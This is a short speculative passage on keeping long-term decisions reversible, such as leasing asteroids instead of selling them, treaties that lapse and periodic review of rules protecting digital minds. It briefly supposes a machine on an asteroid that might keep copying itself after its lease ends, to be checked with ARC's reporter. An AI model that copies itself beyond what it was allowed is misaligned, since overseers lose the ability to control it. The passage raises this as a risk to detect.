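When people must decide before they can work out what they want, they could choose an option that is easy to reverse. They might lease an asteroid to a company for 20 years instead of selling it. A space treaty could lapse unless the parties renewed it, and a rule that protects digital minds could come up for review every five years. People could use ARC's reporter to find out whether a machine on the asteroid could keep copying itself after the lease ended.

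The reporter couldn't choose the default for how to treat programs that might be minds. If people treat the programs as minds until they know better, they lose some of the benefits of AI, and if they treat them as tools, the programs bear the risk. A lease also favors its holder, since 20 years of rapid growth could make a company powerful enough to refuse to leave. The terms would have to limit how much the company could gain before the first review, and if the doubling time were a month, that review would need to come within months.
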